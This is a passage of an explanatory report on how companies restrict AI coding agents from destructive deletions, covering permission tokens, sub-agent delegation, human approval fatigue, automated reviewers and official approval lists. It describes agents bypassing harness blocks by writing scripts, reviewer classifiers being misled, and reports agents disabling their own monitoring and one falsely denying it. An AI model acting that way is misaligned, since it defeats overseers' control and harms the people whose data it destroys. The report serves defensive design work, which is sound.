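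### What still holds when the model is wrong

A company can restrict an agent through the prompt, the harness, the token or the platform. These restrictions differ mainly in what they still prevent after the model has chosen a harmful command.

| Place | What it still prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing for certain | The model misreads or overrides the rule |
| Harness | Commands that it sees and recognises | The agent reaches the same result by another route |
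| Token | Anything outside its environment and actions | The agent picks a wrong target inside the scope, or finds a broader token |
| Platform | Any request that breaks the rule, whichever tool sent it | The agent may change the rule, or the platform takes it for a person |

A rule in the prompt can influence which command the model chooses, but it can't stop a wrong command once the model has chosen it. The harness can still refuse to run that command. It also has information that the platform lacks, such as the conversation and the folder the agent is working in. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses trusted input to set a limit on the whole task, gives each agent specific permissions that the model's text cannot alter, and checks every tool call against them.

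But a harness has to determine what a command will do. If the harness blocks the usual delete command, an agent can write a short program that deletes the same files, and the harness may detect only a request to run a program. The agent can do this without intending to evade the block, because writing a script is a normal way to do the job.

Limits on a token apply whether or not the harness interprets the command correctly. If the token had been limited to web domains, Railway's API would have refused the agent's request, however it was phrased. The platform's own settings protect against more, because they also apply when the agent finds somebody else's token, and soft delete works even when the deletion is fully authorised.

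A company should therefore put the restrictions it most depends on in the token and the platform. The harness suits checks that need context, and written instructions reduce how often the other layers are needed.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent often hands part of its task to a second agent, as Codex did before the deletion of Shumer's files. The second agent should have the same permissions as the first at most, and preferably fewer. For example, an agent that can read production databases and delete test databases can start a second agent to write a report and give it only the read permission.

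South describes two ways to enforce this. In one, the first agent asks a central server for a narrower token on the helper's behalf. The company can cancel such tokens centrally, but each request adds a delay. In the other, the first agent creates a narrower token itself, using a format that lets anyone holding a token add restrictions but not remove them. This is faster and works without a connection to the server. But if the company cancels the first agent's access, it has no immediate way to tell every service to reject the helpers' tokens.

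That delay matters in an emergency because an engineer who stops an agent that is deleting the wrong files may assume the danger is over while a helper continues with a valid token. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that tracks who authorised whom. When somebody withdraws an authorisation, a shared helper keeps its access only if another valid chain of authorisations still leads to it.

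Narrow tokens can also fail when agents act on each other's requests. A helper that cannot delete databases might ask an agent that can, and the second agent may comply without checking whether the helper was entitled to ask. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as a form of the confused deputy problem. The service that receives the final request therefore needs a record of the whole chain of requests. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), one proposal formally demonstrates that a single unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. The same survey found only two papers on how agents obtain and pass on credentials.

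### Several providers

The problem gets harder when an agent works with more than one cloud provider. A company might have a rule that agents may change a database's settings but never delete it. Azure has a separate permission for removing delete protection, but AWS and Google's Cloud SQL treat removing it as an ordinary settings change, and Railway's project tokens do not limit actions at all. The company would have to implement the rule differently on each of the four, and the results would not be equivalent.

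Identities do not transfer well either. AWS's label for agent requests has no meaning on Azure, and another company cannot automatically determine what an agent may do from an identity issued by Google Cloud. South reports that existing standards work well inside one organisation but leave significant gaps between organisations. A gateway that holds credentials for every provider could apply one set of rules to all of them. But a fault in that gateway could do more damage than a fault in any other system in the company, so its designers have to weigh consistency against that risk.

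### Speed and upkeep

Measurements of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary suggest that the checks take little time. Reliability is a more serious concern, because if the gateway or its records are unavailable, agents cannot make any changes, including ones that would repair the outage. Staff therefore need a break-glass route that agents cannot use.

Upkeep probably takes the most work. Every agent needs an identity, an owner, and someone to remove its access when the company stops using the agent. Permissions also tend to accumulate. AWS warns that an agent that starts with read-only access can gradually gain permission to write and delete across several services, because developers add permissions for new tasks and seldom remove those no longer needed. For a system like KedgeFlow, engineers also have to write and test an adapter for each kind of resource, then check that agents can't reach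 the resource any other way.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that nobody can list every operation an agent might need, and that companies should reuse the access rules they already have for employees. This saves a lot of work, but an agent that inherits an employee's access can also delete whatever that employee can. A workable compromise is to let the agent inherit the employee's read permissions and to set separate rules for the much smaller number of destructive operations.

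A small team can limit its agents' authority without a certificate system. It can keep its production credentials in the service that deploys its software, let agents propose changes to the files that service reads, and give the agents their own tokens for staging. This would have kept Grigorev's agent away from the course platform, though each change to the platform would have taken him a few extra minutes.

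## Whether human approval catches a wrong deletion

Even if an agent's permissions are narrow, most companies will have a person approve some destructive operations. Approval prevents a wrong deletion only if the approver notices the mistake, and the evidence suggests that people often don't, especially after approving many similar requests.

### Habituation to warnings

A browser warning resembles an approval prompt because both ask the user to decide whether to stop or carry on. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, carrying on past a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. They carried on past 33 percent of warnings about a site's encryption in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To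 Ignore Security Warnings*. The gap is wide enough to suggest that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it, although the two browsers also have different users.

People also respond less to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning had already weakened the second time they saw it.

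In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured how habituation affects what people notice. They had online participants dismiss the same dialog box repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. Participants who had seen the box often were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen it rarely. An engineer who has approved twenty deletions in staging and is then asked to approve one in production is in much the same position, because the new prompt may differ by a single word.

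Rest only partly restores people's attention to warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and found that attention to warnings fell during each session and did not fully recover overnight. In a second, three-week experiment, people installing phone apps paid less and less attention to permission warnings. Prompts about harmless matters may also contribute. *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) found that habituation to a frequent, routine notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. A tool that asks for approval to read every file could therefore make people less careful when it asks to delete a database.

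Most of these participants were ordinary computer users with little at stake. Engineers know their systems better and are accountable for losses, but they also see far more prompts. Hospitals offer some evidence about professionals who must select the right record under pressure. According to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians place more than 99.9 percent of orders for the correct patient, but the rest could still amount to about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States. Training and strong reasons to be careful reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

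### How people approve agents' commands

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of the tool's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they do push back on some requests, though not necessarily for safety reasons.

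Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out how often people refuse a harmful command. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers might be more careful with their company's database. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which probably made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default. Even if engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost half of them.

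Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review is therefore a weak sign that someone also reads commands carefully, which matters because a deletion may leave no trace in the code.

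Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported less care than those who reported none, with 70 percent often approving actions without close review, compared with 43 percent. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the incidents they hear about and the requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less care than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages are less informative than the pattern.

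Many people skip some or all of the approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some rules allowed any command that starts Python, which in practice permits almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A company that relies on these prompts to protect production therefore has the same problem as one that lets the caller switch off delete protection.

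### What to show the approver

Even an attentive approver needs the right information. Suppose an agent that is removing old test databases asks permission to run this command:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier "$DB" \
  --skip-final-snapshot --delete-automated-backups
```

The approver cannot tell which database the variable `DB` refers to. A more useful request would be:

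```
Delete database:  orders
Environment:      PRODUCTION
Contents:         212 tables, 48 million rows
Last write:       4 seconds ago
Recovery:         no final snapshot, automatic backups deleted
Agent's task:     remove old test databases
```

The approver can now see that the target doesn't fit the task. The platform or the harness has to look up these details itself, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging would describe the database as staging.

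Researchers have tested some features of such a request, while others are mainly common sense.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Real name of the target, and its environment | Indirect support from hospital studies |
| Number of records affected | Common advice |
| Dry run | Tested with AI reviewers, not people |
| Typing the resource's name | A similar step worked in a dialog experiment |
| Delay before the person can approve | Helped in dialog experiments |
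| Warning that changes its appearance | Helped in laboratory and field experiments |
| Approver other than the requester | Common advice |

In a hospital study of 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, clinicians made significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the electronic record displayed the patient's photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a children's hospital system, photographs were associated with 40 percent lower odds of a clinician placing an order, withdrawing it and placing it again, which often indicates a wrong patient. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the effect. Photographs don't interrupt clinicians, so they shouldn't cause fatigue. The nearest equivalent for engineers would be a permanent,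 conspicuous label on every production console.

There is better evidence for making engineers type the resource's name than for making them type a fixed phrase. In the dialog experiment, the two designs that made participants interact with the field whose text had changed kept working however often people had seen the box. Typing "orders" similarly makes an engineer interact with the word that distinguishes production from test. People can learn to type a fixed phrase, such as AWS's "delete me", without thinking. Copying and pasting the name would probably weaken the effect, and an agent that controls the engineer's screen could also type the name.

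A short delay also helped more participants notice the change. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that varying a warning's appearance slowed habituation and led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time. Varying a prompt's appearance adds no information about the target, so it is best used to draw the approver's attention to details already in the prompt.

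Showing the effects of a command may be the most valuable addition. In the developer survey, people who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands. For commands whose effects are not obvious from their text, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it changes and the connections it attempts. An AI reviewer then compares these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

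`make clean` normally removes temporary build files, but a project's settings can make the same command delete the source code as well. To test this, the researchers created 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
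|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When given predicted effects instead of observed ones, the reviewer prevented slightly more harm but remained so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless commands. People would soon turn off a reviewer like that. With a weaker model as the reviewer, observed effects reduced needless blocks but not harm, so a tired person may not benefit as much as the stronger model did.

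Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, so it cannot try out the deletion of a cloud database. The cloud platform would have to report what the deletion would remove. Terraform's plan does this for the resources Terraform manages, but nobody read the plan closely enough before the loss at DataTalks.Club.

A second approver may add less protection than people expect. If two people each independently refuse 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, at least one of them refuses 25.4 percent (1 − 0.864²). The gain is smaller if each assumes the other has checked. Multi-party approval is therefore a stronger defence against a stolen account than against mistakes.

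### Automated reviewers

Caper's reviewer is experimental, but Anthropic and OpenAI already use a second model to approve commands in their coding agents. The reviewer allows most actions and usually sends the agent a reason when it blocks one, so the agent can try something safer. A person is asked only when the agent cannot make progress or needs explicit permission.

In Anthropic's version, auto mode, Claude Code first allows actions that only read data, then edits to files inside the project. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks the rest in two steps. A quick check errs towards blocking, then a second check reconsiders only the blocked actions, with more reasoning. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool returns to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and a later release made it the default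 on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

OpenAI's version, auto-review, depends on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected 7. After those rejections, the agent found another way forward in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

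Published error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Missed 11% |
| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous clean-up, cancellation and restart tasks | Missed 81% of unsafe actions |
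| Auto-review | Requests to leave OpenAI's sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |

The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 81 percent comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 128 tasks run in April. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel a "stale" job on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Over a third of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Among the actions the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. This result does not contradict Anthropic's,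 because the tasks were chosen to be confusing, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But a wrong deletion often begins with this kind of confusion, so the test is more relevant here than an average over ordinary coding.

The case for automated reviewers is that they do not tire and that they leave people with fewer and better questions. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat in long sessions, while the testers' fell. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under auto mode contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes and may have given the agent different work in each, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference. Auto mode also has a commercial benefit, since Claude works nine times longer between interruptions,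 according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

The main objection is that a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake when it deleted the batch of 120 jobs. A similar model checking that decision might repeat the error.

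Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would not fill the gap. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 and caused 1,053 interruptions. A separate delay or backup would protect against the remaining 110 commands much better than a second review of the same text.

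A reviewer can also lack the facts it needs. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool output so that they can't mislead it. The classifier therefore may not be able to check whether a job or database name came from a reliable lookup. It would have had difficulty with Lemos's loss, where an ordinary test clean-up was dangerous because of an address in a settings file. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool output and can look things up itself, though it rarely does, and the extra text gives an attacker more opportunity to mislead it.

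Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though testers missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. But a rare request that identifies the database and its contents is very different from the fiftieth prompt of a session. The automated reviewer can keep such requests rare, but the company also needs a firm rule about which operations must reach a person. Otherwise, a deletion that the reviewer wrongly considers safe will never reach one.

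### Whose agreement a deletion needs

A tool's permission mode may suggest that a person has to approve deletions when the agent can make some of them alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 13 configurations of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading a stored password, it worked out the smallest group of participants (the agent, the user and any AI reviewer) who could bring it about.

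For Codex, the results for deleting files were:

| Permission mode | Inside the project folder | Outside the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Agent alone | Agent and user |
| Approve for me | Agent alone | Agent and AI reviewer |
| Full Access | Agent alone | Agent alone |

The sandbox blocks deletions outside the project folder until someone approves them. Inside the folder, Codex relied on checks of individual commands, which did not reliably enforce approval. Chen and colleagues reported this to OpenAI in September 2026, so later versions may behave differently. A company that wants a person to approve every deletion should therefore confirm that something blocks unapproved deletions.

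With Full Access, Codex could bring about all 599 outcomes, only two more than in either of the other modes, but 279 of them no longer needed anyone else's agreement. People who turn on Full Access to avoid interruptions are therefore mostly giving up a second participant's agreement.

The other tools differed widely. In Gemini CLI's default mode, 473 of 552 possible outcomes needed the user's confirmation, but in its most permissive mode only 7 did. Turning on an AI reviewer added a participant to nearly all of the outcomes. In both OpenCode configurations, including the one meant for planning, the agent could bring about every possible outcome alone. Adding agents did not necessarily add a check, because a helper with the same permissions as the first agent can act without the first agent.

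These counts show who has to take part but don't measure how well they do it. A user who approves every prompt without reading it counts as a full participant, so a mode that scores well on separation can still let a wrong deletion through.

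## Which operations to reserve for humans

People approve nearly everything they are asked about, so a company should ask them about only a few carefully chosen operations. Government agencies and an industry group have published lists it can start from.

### Official lists

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, has the most detailed list. Five of its controls call for dual authorisation, meaning two authorised people must approve an operation. They cover privileged commands, changes to system components, the movement or deletion of audit records (logs of who did what), the deletion of backups, and the wiping of storage media. For changes, backups and media, NIST expects both people to have the skills to judge whether the operation is right. It also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Each organisation decides which commands,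 components and backups the controls apply to, so organisations that follow the catalogue could protect quite different things.

These controls are mostly optional, even for the US government. Federal agencies start from one of NIST's three baseline sets of controls, depending on whether a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. None of the three includes the dual-authorisation controls for commands, changes, audit records and backups. The high-impact baseline includes a mechanism that blocks changes until a designated approver agrees, but it requires only one approver. Outside government, use of the catalogue is voluntary, as NIST (2017) noted in a draft of the current edition.

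NIST also wrote the baselines without assuming that an organisation faces insider threats, and it advises organisations that face them to add controls. It recommends dual authorisation as one control against insiders. An agent running under an employee's login has an insider's access, so an agency that uses such agents has good reason to add dual authorisation.

Contractors face a similar choice. A separate NIST publication covers contractors' systems that hold sensitive government information. Its 2021 edition includes a requirement for dual authorisation of critical or sensitive operations, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) do not expect agencies to select every requirement in this year's revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. The requirements bind a contractor only if a contract,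 grant or other agreement includes them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*.

NIST wrote its catalogue before companies used AI agents, but newer guidance covers them directly. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated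 the advice to keep human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025). It recommends human approval for privileged operations, irreversible changes and decisions that change an agent's goal. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, such approval is useful because an agent can work as designed and still take steps that a person would probably not approve, when its permissions are too broad or its limits unclear.

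The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these that is a law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and can remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. High-risk systems include safety components of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A coding agent with access to a company's database would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and does not mention deletions.

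An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Source | What needs a person | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Two people for selected commands, changes, audit records, backups and media | Only if an agency or contract adopts it |
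| Six cyber security agencies | Resets, outgoing connections, deletion of critical records or logs | No |
| OWASP | Privileged operations, irreversible changes, changes of goal | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of high-risk systems, with a way to stop them | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under all three lists, people should control irreversible deletions, and two lists specifically mention logs. The lists differ on the number of approvers, and only the one from the cyber security agencies includes resets. None defines "high impact" numerically, so a company that adopts all three still has to decide whether restarting a particular database qualifies.

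### A rule for deciding

A company can set that threshold by comparing what a review saves with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a request is wrong, *a* the share of wrong requests that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss if a wrong request goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *a* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when:

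*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to delete a production database is wrong, that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and that a wrong deletion costs $2 million. A review is then worth up to $100 (0.0001 × 0.5 × $2,000,000). If soft delete cuts the loss to $500, the same review is worth 2.5 cents, which is less than the cost of the time it takes to open the request. These figures are illustrative, as are others in this section without a named source, and a company would need to substitute its own.

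The example shows why soft delete is often a better investment than approval. But soft delete reduces the loss to a few hundred dollars only if staff quickly notice the deletion and restore the data. If customers couldn't place orders for an hour, the loss might be $50,000, and a review would be worth $2.50.

The answer also depends heavily on the reviewer. At the 13.6 percent refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, the $100 review would be worth about $27. Unnecessary reviews reduce this value further because reviewers catch less as the number of prompts grows. If trivial requests lowered a reviewer's catch rate from a half to a quarter, every important review would lose half its value. Companies tend to add too many approvals because that loss does not appear in the cost of any single trivial request.

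The software has to add up the losses from requests that share a cause, or an agent could stay below the threshold by splitting a large deletion into small ones. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites because of one wrong list, and a reviewer who judged each deletion separately would have seen 883 fairly small losses. If a batch contains 1,000 deletions that would each cost $500 to reverse, the total loss is $500,000 and a review of the whole batch is worth $25.

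### Rare and unbounded losses

An average is a sensible guide for a company that makes thousands of similar decisions and can absorb some bad results, but not when a single loss could close the company, because no later savings could make up for it. The inputs are also hard to estimate in these cases. A team that deletes two encryption keys a year cannot measure how often its requests are wrong, and nobody can put a reliable price on the loss of a hospital's patient records. Some of the harm also falls on other people, such as the pension fund members who could not log in during UniSuper's outage, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little.

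For these operations, the chance of a disaster over a long period is a more useful measure. If a company makes 50 requests a year and one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of at least one wrong request in ten years is about 4.9 percent. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong requests reduces the chance of a wrong operation to 2.5 percent, and a second, independent reviewer who also catches half reduces it to 1.2 percent. If that is still too high for the loss of all the company's data, an immutable copy is probably a better response than a third reviewer, because it limits the loss even when every reviewer misses the mistake.

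### Three classes of operation

The table below applies this reasoning to common operations. Automatic operations run without approval, within limits that software enforces. For operations that need one approval, an agent or an engineer makes the request and another person approves the exact action and target. Human-only operations need two people, who each prove that they are present, for example by touching a hardware key. An agent may draft the request for one of these operations but has no credentials to carry it out.

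| Operation | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one replica | Automatic | Other copies carry the load |
| Restart a database cluster | One approval | Short outage, no lost data |
| Restart a whole region | Human-only, two people | Recovery may take hours |
| Delete test data | Automatic | Cheap to recreate |
| Delete production data, with soft delete | One approval | Recoverable, but causes an outage |
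| Delete production data, without soft delete | Human-only, two people | Permanent, apart from backups |
| Let backups expire on schedule | Automatic | Staff approved the schedule |
| Delete backups early | Human-only, two people | Removes the last means of recovery |
| Delete an encryption key | Human-only, two people | Can destroy data and backups together |
| Withdraw an agent's permission | Automatic | Reduces what the agent can damage |
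| Grant a permission | Same as the most dangerous operation it allows | The holder can then perform that operation |
| Turn off delete protection | Same as the deletion it allows | The deletion can follow within a second |
| Mute one alert for an hour | One approval | Limited and temporary |
| Turn off monitoring or delete its logs | Human-only, two people | Hides later mistakes |

Restarting a replica, one of several copies of a service, does little harm while the others can handle the traffic, so the software should check their capacity first and limit how many restart at once. Restarting a whole database cluster interrupts every program that uses it, but usually for minutes and without losing stored data. If the outage would cost $20,000, one request in 1,000 is wrong, and review catches half of the wrong ones, each review saves $10 on average, which pays for a few minutes of an engineer's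 time. The case for requiring approval is therefore modest, and a small company whose outage would cost $1,000 could reasonably automate cluster restarts.

Many services in a region may need one another to start, and staff may not know how long a restart takes, as AWS found when it restarted parts of S3. If the loss is $5 million and the error rate is the same, one review is worth $2,500. A second reviewer who catches half of what the first misses is worth another $1,250. Staff restart whole regions so rarely that requiring two approvals adds almost nothing to their workload.

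Agents and scripts constantly need to delete test data, and asking people to approve each deletion would wear out their attention for no benefit. But the test data must be in a separate account that holds nothing valuable. Labeling a database as a test database is not enough, since Lemos's project settings gave that label to a live one.

Deleting a whole production database, a storage volume or a large batch of production data needs an approval even with soft delete. Deleting data that is in use causes an outage, and the loss of unused data may go unnoticed until the recovery period has ended. One approval is enough only if the requester cannot end that period early and staff have practised restoring the data. Routine deletions by an application, such as removing a message at a customer's request, do not need this approval.

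Two people should approve any deletion of backups before their scheduled expiry. The usual reason for deleting them early is to save on storage costs, which can wait until two people are available. An attacker or a confused agent may also delete the backups just before or after the original data, so a request to delete them is most suspicious when they are most valuable. Daily expiry needs no further approval because somebody has already approved the schedule, but two people should approve any shortening of it, since that also deletes backups early.

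Deleting an encryption key requires approval from two people and a waiting period. The approvers may not be able to identify everything that depends on the key, so the delay gives other staff a chance to object. Disabling a key is easier to reverse but can still take a service offline, so it requires one person's approval.

**Permissions and safeguards.** An agent that can grant itself permission to delete backups can in effect delete them. The six agencies recommend that agents never change their own privileges. The same reasoning applies to people. If deleting backups takes two people, giving someone the power to delete them alone should also take two. Otherwise an administrator could avoid the second approver by changing a role first.

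Revoking an agent's permission is usually safe to automate. But revoking a service's permission to use its encryption key should require one person's approval, because Camunda warns that this can freeze a customer's cluster.

Turning off delete protection belongs in the same class as deleting the resource it protects. If its rule were weaker, a requester could remove the protection without meeting the rule for deletion. If its rule were stronger, the rule for deletion would have no effect, because anyone deleting the resource would first have to meet the stronger one. It is best to approve both steps as a single operation and to turn the protection back on if the deletion does not follow. Turning protection on can be automatic.

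Monitoring is in the strictest class because one monitor may cover thousands of operations, and losing it makes every later mistake harder to find. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, and that one then falsely denied doing so. Staff still need a quick way to silence a faulty alert, so the table requires only one person's approval to mute a single alert for an hour.

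### Urgent repairs at night

A common objection to requiring a second approver is that a service may fail at three in the morning, when one is hard to reach. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and the approver takes ten minutes to respond, the delay costs $10,000, and most reviews are worth less than that.

However, most urgent repairs do not need two people. Restarting a replica, adding capacity, undoing a software release and restoring a backup into a new database are automatic or need one approval, which an engineer on duty can give when an agent makes the request. Repairs rarely require deleting a backup or an encryption key. If a full disk stops the database and an agent proposes deleting old backups to make room, enlarging the disk would fix the problem just as fast without destroying any data.

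Restarting a region is the difficult case, because it may be the only way to end an outage. But if the region is already down, a restart cannot take it down again, so a mistake does less harm than in a healthy region. The person leading the response could then reasonably approve the restart alone, after checking that it will not slow recovery. The same person should not be able to delete production data alone, even during an outage, because the data may still be intact.

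NIST's catalogue allows an audited override of access controls when human life or an organisation's critical work is threatened. The organisation decides in advance who may use the override and under what conditions. Break-glass access serves this purpose if it covers only the operations that end emergencies.

### Automatic scaling

Services that adjust their capacity to demand may remove hundreds of servers a day. Nobody could review each removal, and a delay would waste money or slow the service down. People should instead approve limits, such as the minimum number of servers, the maximum rate of removal and the groups of servers that the software may change, and let the software remove servers within them without further approval.

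This works only if the servers hold no unique data, since AWS's Auto Scaling can terminate even protected ones.

Changes to scaling rules need approval according to the harm they permit. Raising the minimum from 10 servers to 12 costs a little money and can be automatic within a budget. Lowering it to zero could shut the service down, so it needs the same approval as stopping the service directly. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to shut down a service could do so by editing its scaling rules.

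Approved rules can also have effects that nobody foresaw, as the expiry date on UniSuper's private cloud did. Software that deletes things automatically should therefore publish a list of what it will delete next, and pause for a person to review it only if the list suddenly grows or includes a resource in use.

### Physical plant

In a power station or a chemical works, waiting for approval can be more dangerous than making a mistake. If pressure is rising in a tank, a valve may have to open within seconds. NIST therefore does not require dual authorisation for audit records when people must respond immediately to protect the public or the environment, and it asks organisations to consider the risk of delay before requiring it for privileged commands.

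The catalogue also describes a safe mode for systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Engineers define in advance the conditions that trigger it and the few operations that remain available. The system enters safe mode automatically when it detects those conditions, or an operator can switch it on by hand. Nobody needs to approve the change at the time because the engineers have already made the decision.

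This supports an exception for actions that move a plant towards a safe state, though the safe state is not always "off". A furnace may be safest shut down, but a reactor's cooling pump and an operating theatre's ventilation have to keep running. An AI agent told only to be careful cannot reliably work out the safe state during an emergency. Engineers who know the plant need to define it, and simple control equipment should bring it about, so that the plant can still reach it if the agent or the network has failed.

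The exception should not extend to actions that remove a safety margin. Disabling an alarm, raising a pressure limit or loading a new control program can be presented as an urgent repair, but each leaves the plant less protected. These actions should be reserved for humans even when the plant is idle and losing money. When people may be in danger, operators need to be free to depart from any general rule, but they should decide beforehand which departures they might need.

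### Agents more reliable than their reviewers

If agents keep improving, human review may eventually do more harm than good. The cost rule already covers part of this objection. If an agent's error rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the value of a review falls from $100 to $1. Reviewers also refuse some good requests. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2 percent of them and each refusal costs $200 in lost time, the average cost of a review rises by about $4, which is more than the $1 it saves.

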